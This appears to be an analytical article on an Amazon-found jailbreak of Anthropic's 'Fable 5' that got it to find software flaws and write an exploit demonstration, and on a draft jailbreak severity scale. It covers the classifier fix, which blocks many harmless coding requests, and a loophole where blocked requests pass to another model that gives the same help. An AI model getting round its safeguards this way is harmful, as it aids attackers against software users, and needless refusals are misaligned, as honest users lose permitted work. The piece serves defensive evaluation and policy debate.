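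It is also unclear how narrow the technique was. It unlocked one behaviour, but an attacker could try it on any program whose code they had. A jailbreak that only got a model to find unknown flaws in widely used software would be narrow by Anthropic's definition and could still be extremely harmful.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Many less capable models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic names could produce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any jailbreak.

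This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers almost no uplift. Anyone who wanted them could have used a cheaper model.

The comparison does not show what else the technique could have unlocked. A task that Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to reveal Mythos's distinctive abilities. To find out whether the jailbreak reached Fable 5's stronger abilities, testers would have to try it on flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no unique abilities, but its post describes only the tasks in Amazon's report.

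Some of the flaws were also publicly known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. This could make a weak model look better at finding flaws than it would be on new code. It matters less for the flaws the researchers planted.

Models that "could find" the same flaw may also differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one model finds a certain kind of flaw nine times out of ten and another finds it once in ten. The weaker model would almost certainly find it within 30 tries, but an attacker who scanned 1,000 flawed programs once each would find about 900 flaws with the first model and 100 with the second. Anthropic's post gives no success rates or numbers of attempts.

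Anthropic was losing revenue and preparing to sell shares to the public when it ran these tests on its own product, so it had a strong financial interest in this result. Others support parts of it. Moussouris, who read the report, also concluded that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. However, Stamos organised the open letter, and Moussouris signed it. Now that Anthropic has blocked the technique, it could publish the test code and the answers so that someone less involved could repeat the comparison.

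Anthropic had made a similar argument about another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. Kovacs reports that the company said some of the answers contained only public information and others had not come from Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which may explain the answers that came from another model. Testers therefore have to check which model wrote an answer before counting it as a successful jailbreak.

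### The fix and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon Web Services, praised the new safeguards in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, but did not discuss Amazon's original findings.

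The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic's earlier classifiers also did well in an automated test before members of the public got past them.

The fix, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the change.

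When attackers are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can block many more honest requests than malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 100,000 requests to repair code come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would block 99 attackers' requests and 1,998 honest ones, or about 20 honest requests for each malicious one. Blocking that many honest requests may be justified if it prevents a serious attack, but not if it only denies attackers help that any other model would give.

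When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker who uses Amazon's technique on the same code could therefore still get the same help. The classifier makes people safer only if the technique could also have unlocked something that Opus 4.8 cannot do, which the comparison did not rule out. If it could not, the classifier's main benefit was to satisfy the government.

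It is unclear how much the classifier influenced the decision to lift the controls. According to Sobhan, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring back the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

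### A scale for severity

The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since drafted a four-criterion Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even expert hackers | Other available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
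| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works almost at once and takes little skill with AI models | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret |

The tester adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

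*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of Anthropic's jailbreak ratings. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's jailbreak gave no capability gain and would also be rated CJS-0, although it was easy to use and soon appeared in the news. If the same technique had found flaws that no other model could find, all four criteria would count and the rating could be high. The rating therefore depends on the capability gain, and the measured gain depends on which tasks the testers try. A jailbreak should not be rated CJS-0 until someone has tried it on the hardest tasks the model can do.

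### The same jailbreak at two different times

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over many of the world's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool can. That jailbreak would be severe because the capability gain is large. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

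Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do makes sense for deciding which one to fix first, since blocking an answer that is available everywhere protects nobody. But a falling score does not mean the public is safer. Suppose 100 attackers can use a dangerous ability when only one jailbroken model offers it, and 1,000 can use it once five models do. Each jailbreak now adds little and scores close to zero, even though the number of attackers has grown tenfold. Log4Shell is a reassuring example because software companies have had years to repair the flaw, but a general ability to find new flaws does not become harmless in this way.

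Fable 5's advantage faded within six months. In December, UK AISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks. A jailbreak that unlocked only that level of hacking in Fable 5 would have provided a large capability gain in June but little or none in December.

### Weaknesses of the scale

Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. If all four ran from 0 to 4, a famous trick that helps attackers only slightly could get 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12, while a secret technique that gives experts a major new ability could get 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8. The first may be more urgent, because more people can use it today. But the second would be worse if a hostile government had also found it. The developer cannot know whether one has, so it should treat a low score for discoverability as a guess.

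Adding the points is easier to defend if each point multiplies the risk by the same amount, because addition is then equivalent to multiplying risks, as in an estimate of expected harm. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", but does not show in its explanation of the criteria that a point for breadth raises the risk as much as a point for capability gain.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the scale with CVSS, which has rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave companies a common way to describe how severe a flaw is, but many used its scores alone to decide which flaws to fix first. The scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. The US government has stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on them.

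Anthropic's scale has the same gap, because its four criteria do not cover what the model has access to. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot may produce embarrassing text, while the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers could shut the company down. Reviewers can raise a score to account for this, but two companies might then rate the same jailbreak differently.

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models also has a conflict of interest. The rule against lowering a score helps little, because the developer can decide at the start that the capability gain is zero. Resilient Cyber would prefer scoring by an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, but the objection is sound. In the Fable 5 dispute, officials who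 distrusted Anthropic's comparison would have had no reason to trust its score either.

Anthropic has called its scale an early draft and asked for criticism. An industry-wide rating, like the one the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November, would make companies less likely to invent their own scales, but the Forum represents the developers whose models the ratings would cover. CAISI would be a more independent judge of capability gain. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so CAISI could measure what weaker models can do before the next dispute.
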